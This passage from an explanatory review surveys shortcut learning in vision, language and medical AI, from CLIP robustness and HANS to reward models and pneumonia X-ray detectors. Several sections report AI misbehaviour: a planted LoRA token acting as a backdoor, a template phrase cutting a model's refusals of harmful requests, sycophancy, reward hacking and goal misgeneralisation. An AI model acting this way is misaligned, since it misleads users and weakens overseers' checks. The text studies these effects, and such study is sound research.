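|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 points |
| ImageNetV2 | +5.8 points |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 points |
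| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 points |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 points |

Even on ImageNetV2, where adaptation improved CLIP's accuracy, it moved the model closer to the trend. Baek and colleagues' line predicts 75.4% for a model with 85.4% on ImageNet, and the adapted CLIP scored 75.9%. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 therefore fell from about 5.8 points to 0.5.

Radford and colleagues say that this training removes almost all of the robustness benefit. That seems too strong for ImageNet-R, where the adapted model still classified 84.2% of images correctly. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models with five architectures and found that their robustness fell but remained significant for almost all of the pretraining datasets. An earlier study by Andreassen and colleagues, which Fang and colleagues cite, found that effective robustness fell almost continuously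 during fine-tuning.

This probably happens because fine-tuning rewards every cue that predicts ImageNet's labels, including cues that exist only because of how people collected its photographs. Consistent with this, a linear classifier trained on 16 labelled pictures per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust, and its effective robustness fell further as the number of pictures grew. Radford and colleagues did not establish the cause, but their image encoder stayed the same throughout, so the loss of robustness in this experiment came entirely from how the last layer weighted the features.

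Averaging a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning can keep part of the gain. This technique, called WiSE-FT, uses

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

with α between 0 and 1. If only the last layer differs, averaging the parameters also averages the scores. The following example uses α = 0.5 and gives the amount by which the correct class outscores its main rival.

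| Picture | Before | After | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Rare dog breed | −1.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

Each original model gets one picture wrong, but the averaged model gets both right. This works when the model that is right about a picture is more confident than the one that is wrong. If the scores for the cow were +1.0 and −2.0, the averaged model would get it wrong. When fine-tuning changes every layer, averaging the parameters no longer gives the same result as averaging the scores, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide.

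Crabbé and colleagues found that in most robust CLIP models, a few of the numbers in an image's embedding are far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and much higher when there are extreme ones. Kurtosis dropped after fine-tuning and was about 3 in networks trained only on ImageNet. When they averaged models from before and after fine-tuning in different proportions, kurtosis closely followed effective robustness. The extreme values could help to identify a robust model without shifted test data, but the correlation does not show that they cause the robustness.

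### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal based on the errors of a CLIP model. They collected recent animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 animals, they kept the backgrounds on which the model was most and least accurate, if the gap exceeded 5 percentage points. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

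| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to build the test | LAION, 400 million pairs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
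| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

Among models that did equally well on the easy backgrounds, those trained on ImageNet tended to do better on the hard ones. For instance, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 both scored about 85% on easy backgrounds, but on hard ones the ImageNet model scored 75.0% and the CLIP model 70.3%. (ViT-L is a larger vision transformer than ViT-B, and the number after the slash is the width of its image patches in pixels.) Among the CLIP models, training ViT-B/16 on five times as much LAION data made almost no difference. Larger networks and better-filtered data helped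 considerably more.

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier tests made CLIP look too robust because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. CounterAnimal is biased the other way, because they used a CLIP model's errors to decide which backgrounds count as hard, and other CLIP models probably share many of those errors. The paper's abstract describes the effect on ImageNet models as limited, yet ResNet-50 lost 15.4 points, slightly more than OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The results show that CLIP has its own weaknesses, but they don't show that training on ImageNet generally produces more robust models.

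Backgrounds may also explain less of the drop than the test suggests. A vulture usually spreads its wings in the sky and folds them in a tree, so its pose changes along with the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied OCCAM, a method that separates the object from its background, to the same pictures. For two large CLIP models, the drop was still about 10 and 6 points, so reliance on the background could not be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar classes.

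Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why CLIP's loss does not prevent shortcuts. In their linear model, each image has a core feature with mean 1 and noise σ, and a background feature with strength μ and noise *s*. The background matches the class in nearly all training pairs. If μ is at least 1 + σ²/2 and the model is large enough, the error rate on images with a mismatched background is at least about

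$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2 + 2 - 2\mu}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2 + (2\mu-1)^2 s^2}}\right)$$

With σ = 1, μ = 2 and *s* = 0.5, the fraction is −0.4 and the model gets at least 66% of these images wrong. It gets at least 98% of images with a matching background right. Matching images to captions therefore does not protect the model when the background is a strong enough cue for the caption's words.

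### Correlations that are common on the web

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested CLIP on images and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on text, both zero-shot, using datasets with known spurious features. In MNLI, one of the text datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "never".

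| Dataset | Label, average | Label, worst group | Spurious feature, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.0% | 59.4% | 90.6% |
| Celebrity faces | 81.1% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| CivilComments | 85.8% | 59.3% | 86.7% |
| MNLI | 84.8% | 76.5% | 92.4% |

CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was almost the same as the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for an ERM network trained on it. CLIP had not trained on the correlation between bird type and background that was built into Waterbirds, but most web photographs of waterbirds presumably show water too.

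Larger models and more pretraining data did not reduce the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, either for CLIP or for Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Instructions to ignore the spurious feature raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on the celebrity faces but lowered it by 6 points on CivilComments.

The models were much better at identifying the spurious feature, as the last column shows. Setlur and colleagues used this ability to label the background of each training image automatically, then trained a classifier to minimise the worst group's loss. This classifier did nearly as well as group DRO with human labels. Larger models and more pretraining data improved the results of this kind of training, so scale improved the features even though it did not improve how zero-shot classification used them.

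Zero-shot results also depend on the wording of the captions. "Waterbird" is an unusual word, and CLIP may associate it with any bird near water. In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a worst-group accuracy of 27.6% on Waterbirds for a CLIP ViT-L/14, less than half the figure that Setlur and colleagues report for a model of the same size. Using only the caption templates that best separated the classes for each image raised this accuracy to 47.8%. A smaller CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 41.0% without this selection, so the larger encoder was no advantage here.

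Other studies are more favourable to scale. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well CLIP models distinguish real members of a class from pictures that only contain a spurious cue for it. Larger models did better, and CLIP was more robust to such cues than linear classifiers. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing inside images. Larger CLIP models also had smaller drops on CounterAnimal. Results may differ between studies because more varied data can weaken a correlation that is peculiar to one dataset, while more data from the web will repeat a correlation that holds across the web.

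### Pretraining data in language models

The training data also have the largest influence on a similar trend in language models. A language model's loss on a text is low when it assigns a high probability to the words that actually occur. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Across architectures and training settings, the two losses generally followed a curve of the form

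$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where the *E* terms are the lowest losses that training on a given dataset can reach, and *K* and κ are constants fitted to the models.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time, much as Fang and colleagues had done for CLIP. Switching between three large text collections, FineWeb-Edu, C4 and The Pile, moved the models to clearly different curves. Removing duplicates from The Pile also shifted the curve slightly. Changing the number of parameters, the optimiser settings or the length of text the model could read had little or no effect. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text very differently, also made little difference. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss therefore had similar losses on the test questions.

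For their main comparisons, the researchers trained models with only about 420 million parameters, though they added larger published models where available. Low loss also does not guarantee correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Mamba followed the curve closely but never scored above chance.

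## Do language models and agents still take shortcuts?

Language models still take shortcuts, but the best-known early ones have weakened. Models pretrained on more text rely less on shared words when they compare two sentences, and the strongest models do about as well on newly written school mathematics problems as on older ones. But fine-tuning on data with a strong cue still teaches a model to follow the cue, and training a model on human preferences can teach it to write longer or more agreeable answers. Controlled experiments require access to a model's training, so most use models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters and reveal less about the largest models.

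### Answering without reading the premise

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). For the two main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, yet the classifier did far better without it than always choosing the most common label would.

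| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The clues came from the workers' habits. A quick way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there, or that the people in it are sleeping, so "nobody" and "sleeping" became signs of contradiction. Workers wrote safe entailments by replacing "dog" with "animal", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample entailment included "animals" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts.

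They then tested three models that read both the premise and the hypothesis, scoring them separately on the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right (the easy ones) and those it got wrong (the hard ones). On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. It had clearly learned to use the premise to some extent, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well. Deleting the easy examples from the training data would not fully solve the problem, because it could create new shortcuts. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, "no" would become a sign of the other two labels.

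Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the artefacts either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in three datasets of model-written hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on another model's than on SNLI, so the models seem to produce similar artefacts that differ from those in SNLI. Language models can also ignore the premise when they answer. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) traced false entailments by LLaMA and GPT-3.5 partly to sentences memorised in pretraining.

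### Word overlap and the HANS test

A model that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut by checking whether the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for three versions of this shortcut. The last two columns show how many MNLI training examples support and contradict each version.

| Rule: assume that the premise entails | Example where the rule fails | Support | Contradict |
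|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The rules are right in 89% to 95% of the cases where they apply, so they predict the label about as well as the background does in Waterbirds. About half of the 261 exceptions to the first rule have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could get those right with a second shortcut.

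HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the rules give the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. On the pairs where the rules fail, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got every pair wrong when the subject and object were swapped. Other work had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but training on MNLI did little to encourage it to use that distinction.

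HANS was harder for people than MNLI, but they did not make the same errors as the models. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy on both kinds of pair, and three linguists averaged 97%. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI did not fall. The benefit carried over only partly to sentence types missing from the added data.

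Scores on HANS have risen since, though unevenly. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that RoBERTa scores 74.5% after ordinary training on MNLI, while their figures imply 52.4% for BERT. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested larger language models on six kinds of shortcut, including the three from HANS, and found that the models still frequently relied on these shortcuts.

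### Automatic discovery of shortcuts

HANS works because McCoy and colleagues guessed the shortcuts in advance. UNMASK automates the guessing, then checks whether a classifier uses each pattern. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate samples of the data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

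The method selected ten patterns from MNLI, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither used one of the strongest, in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", even though the odds of the associated label are ten times higher with this pattern than without it. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not guarantee that a model will rely on it. Ravuru and Srivastava also checked 100 of the rewritten texts by hand and found that 94 kept their correct label.

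The patterns defined the groups for correction methods that earlier work had tested with human labels. The best result on HANS came from training the classifier together with a small model that receives only the cues as input, so that learning the same cues does little to lower the classifier's training loss. With some reweighting, this method raised BERT's accuracy to 65.0% and RoBERTa's to 78.6%.

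Retraining only the last layer worked better on CivilComments, the set of online comments, where it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. RoBERTa started lower than BERT here, at 55.7%, although it was 22 points ahead on HANS. More pretraining text evidently helped with word overlap but did not stop the model from associating certain groups with toxicity, an association that is presumably also common on the web. The patterns also missed two of the eight groups, men and women. A method that requires every cue to be a simple true-or-false rule cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style.

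### Sentence structure as a cue for subject matter

In instruction datasets, questions on the same subject often share the same phrasing. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether models use this phrasing to recognise the subject. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. They gave each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's genre, its own template, and fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

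| Wording of the test question | Usual template for that type of fact | Template from another type |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the structure stayed the same, so the model's answers depended little on the sentence's meaning. The largest model's performance fell about as much as the smallest's when the template changed. But the paper's most striking example, where a model answers "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France", is less typical, since random words usually led to wrong answers.

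The experiment's design explains part of the drop. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences that state only that two things are associated, so the template was the main clue to which fact was being asked for. A person reading "Paris is associated with" in the template for genres could not know that the answer should be a country. The experiment shows that models learn to use structure, but the sentences gave them little other information about which fact to supply.

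Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models that other developers had trained. They asked the models to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. When the template changed from a familiar one to a foreign one, accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. They counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as foreign if it did not. Wordings close to a successful one are more likely to succeed, so some gap would appear even without any link between structure and subject. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they cannot confirm what data the model was trained on. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

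In the last experiment, on safety, OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. It refused 2.5% when the requests followed a phrase that usually introduces a harmless reasoning exercise. The effect depended heavily on the phrase, and templates from mathematics questions raised the refusal rate in eight of ten variants.

### A single planted token

Fine-tuning can install a new shortcut even when the cue is tiny. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted one extra token, a date, into the training texts of one class. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the pretrained weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, the correction is

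$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* = 4,096 and a rank *r* of 1, that is 8,192 new numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The researchers then put a date into every one of 25,000 test texts and counted the model's answers.

| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted token | 14,003 | 10,997 |
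| Date in class 0 texts | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date in class 1 texts | 512 | 24,488 |

In a test with rank 64, where every training text of the chosen class contained the same token, that token determined about 98% of the answers. Anyone who knew the token could therefore control the classifier. In a related test with rank 1, as more of the training texts contained the token, the model's answers came to depend only on whether the token was present, and the model's performance worsened.

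The evidence that larger models are equally vulnerable is weaker than the paper suggests. In a harsher test, Mateos Salles and colleagues added tokens to half of the training texts, equal to 10% of each text's length, and measured how much accuracy rose when the test texts also contained the tokens. On film reviews with rank 1, the gain was 20.1 points for a model with 22 million parameters but only 0.95 for Llama-3-8B. Llama may still have relied on the tokens, because it already classified 96% of clean reviews correctly and could gain at most 4 points. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gained 12.3 points, so size alone gives no protection. But its accuracy on clean reviews can't have been above 87.7%, which is low for such a large model, and poor fine-tuning may have contributed.

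Cleaning the data by having a language model paraphrase the texts cut the success rate of manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing tended to remove stray markup but keep dates and country names, which look like part of the content.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) varied how much of the training data contained a cue, with negative film reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Llama 3.2 1B classified 93.2% of unaltered reviews correctly when trained without the cue, and 49.0% when the cue was in 99% of the training data. The unaltered reviews are in lower case, so a model that relies on the cue would label them all positive and be right about half of the time. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

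Word overlap, a natural cue, did less damage. When 99% of Singh's MNLI training examples fitted the overlap rule, Llama scored 95.8% on test examples that also fitted the rule and 81.1% on a balanced set. Singh also proposes a penalty that keeps the model's internal directions for the cue and the label apart. The penalty raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in each of the four comparisons where it helped. These gains need replication because they are so uniform and come from a single random seed.

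Both studies above changed the model's weights. Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, found that models for images and text did not pick up a planted cue from examples in the prompt, and that CLIP-style training resisted cues planted during fine-tuning. CLIP can still learn to associate a background with a caption if the two appear together throughout pretraining. A prompt can also change a model's behaviour without teaching it anything. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for irrelevant text that has this effect. The search succeeded on models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters without access to their internal workings.

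### New and altered mathematics problems

A language model can do well on a mathematics test because it memorised the test, because it uses a shortcut or because it can do the mathematics. GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, has been on the web since 2021, so all three are possible. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the problems and solves a share *s* of the rest, its score is

$$m + (1 - m)\,s$$

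With *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.8, it scores 84% on the old problems and 80% on new ones of equal difficulty.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a new set of problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems word for word tended to drop more, which points to memorisation, although the relationship was loose. The strongest models of the time dropped little or not at all. Even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems, so memorisation accounted for only part of their GSM8K scores.

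Testing a model on new problems cannot expose a shortcut that also works on those problems. School maths problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so "use every number" is a good rule for both GSM8K and GSM1k. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested for this shortcut in *GSM-Symbolic* by adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't, such as that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5 points. Changing only the names and numbers usually had a much smaller effect.

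These figures come from models that have long been surpassed, and the test itself had faults. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated it with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and scored the models on the full set and on the questions that remained after an audit of the added clauses. The audit is necessary because an added clause can change the correct answer. If five apples are rotten and the question is how many apples a shop can sell, it is sensible to subtract five. If 15% of the clauses change the answer and the answer key ignores them, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 85%.

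The retest kept the original scoring rule, which takes the last number in a response as the answer. This rule can also mark correct responses wrong. If a response gives the right total and then mentions the five small kiwis, its answer is recorded as "5". The 2024 losses therefore come partly from a real shortcut and partly from ambiguous questions and faulty scoring, and they are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

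*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of model on natural variations of simple problems to look for weaknesses that standard benchmarks miss. The logic is the same as in HANS, since a model that has learned the intended rule should perform equally well on every version.

### Reward models that prefer length or agreement

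Developers usually train a chat model further on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer *a* a higher score *r* than the other answer *b*. The usual loss is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The chat model then learns to write answers that score highly. Minimising this loss is ordinary training on pairs of answers, so any cue that correlates with the preferred answer can become a shortcut.

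Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to an answer's score for every 100 words and 1 point if the answer is correct. A wrong answer that is 300 words longer than a correct one then scores 0.5 higher, and the reward model gives it a 62% probability of being preferred. A chat model trained on these scores can raise its score just by writing more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training.

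Ravuru and Srivastava looked for such cues in RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons for testing reward models. In one part designed to be neutral, length was still associated with the label (odds ratio 2.0). In another, length and formatting mainly marked the rejected answers, so longer answers are not always preferred. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly, but that part may be meant to reward refusals. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. They did not run a reward model, so these results show which cues were available, but not which ones a model uses.

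Agreement with the user is a harder cue to remove, because users are often right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. The tendency to agree with users is called sycophancy.

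Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic, using a dataset that works like the pictures of stars and moons. A user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the proposal is always correct, and the model learns to confirm it. The model can fit these data equally well by checking the arithmetic or by always agreeing. It is then tested on wrong proposals, and if it confirms them, it has learned to agree.

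Consistency training rewards a model for giving consistent answers across samples or wordings, and needs no correct answers. In tests of seven versions on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each version increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, and only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the version, became less sycophantic. The same training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. It had almost no effect on models' reliance on a planted link between mentions of a restaurant's ambiance and the review's rating.

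Selection can make a fault more common. If 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the scoring rule always ranks those highest, keeping the highest-scoring of every three answers raises the share to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Africa and Mani prove more generally that selection increases a fault whenever higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. In their experiments, however, training on the model's own answers without selection produced much of the change, at least for the faults that became rarer.

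### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent trained by reward can learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a computer game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

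The agent jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as well as before, but used these skills for the wrong purpose. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent in a new environment can no longer do anything useful. An agent with the wrong goal can take a long series of competent steps towards it, whereas an image classifier that mistakes a cow on a beach for a seashore makes a single wrong prediction.

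Other games gave similar results. In one, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, agents kept collecting them even when they had more than enough for the remaining chests. In a maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and tended to go for the gem. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was strictly an error.

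Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made the CoinRun failure much rarer. The shortcut fails in these levels, as it does for waterbirds on land. However, someone must first suspect that the agent relies on the coin's position, which its score on ordinary levels does not show.

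## What have shortcuts done in medical AI?

In medical AI, shortcuts have inflated the test scores of many research models, which then did worse on images from other hospitals. The models relied on cues such as metal markers on X-rays, the staining of tissue and the electronic signature of a scanner. Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are, so knowing where an image came from often helps predict the diagnosis. Most of the studies tested research models on archived images, so they show how such models fail but not how often patients have been harmed.

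### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They kept 3,807 X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for an outside test. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

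Pneumonia was the label on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, regardless of what the images show, therefore does well on the two sets combined. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without that label came from NIH. The rule's AUC is the average of these two percentages, or about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

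A network can follow the rule only if it can recognise the hospital. The researchers trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between sites, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

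| Training data | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, both combined | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test. Within either hospital, where recognising the source doesn't help, it did no better than a model trained on that hospital alone. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its results within the two training hospitals, so the shortcut mainly made the combined score misleading. A clinic that trusted that score would have had more false alarms than it expected. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flagged 29% of X-rays without pneumonia in the combined test and 77% in Indiana.

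Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue by changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set they drew had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
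| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The models' order in Indiana is the exact reverse of their order at the training hospitals, the same pattern as accuracy on the inverse line. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column has a margin of error of 0.09 or 0.10, and the exact order could be partly luck. The loss of the apparent gain is clearer, because all four unbalanced models did significantly worse in Indiana than at the training hospitals and the balanced one did not.

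Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

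Some of the difference between the hospitals came from the labels. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Most Mount Sinai patients were also inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

### COVID-19 models that relied on markers

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to audit them. Like the original developers, they took positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positives came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negatives came from NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources then predicts the diagnosis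 perfectly, which Janizek, speaking to the Allen School (2021), called worst-case confounding.

DeGrave and colleagues built another dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, hoping that images from one region would contain fewer shortcuts, but its positive and negative images still came from separate collections. The two sets of models, one trained on each dataset, had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their own training dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives 0.5, the models lost about half of their advantage over chance in the first case and 60% in the second.

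DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible causes of this drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on fixed image features, lost as much performance, so the size of the network did not explain the drop. The datasets also differed in what counted as "positive", since published figures tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

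To find the cues, they made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges or the diaphragm. They then trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also often added or removed markers and altered the image's edges.

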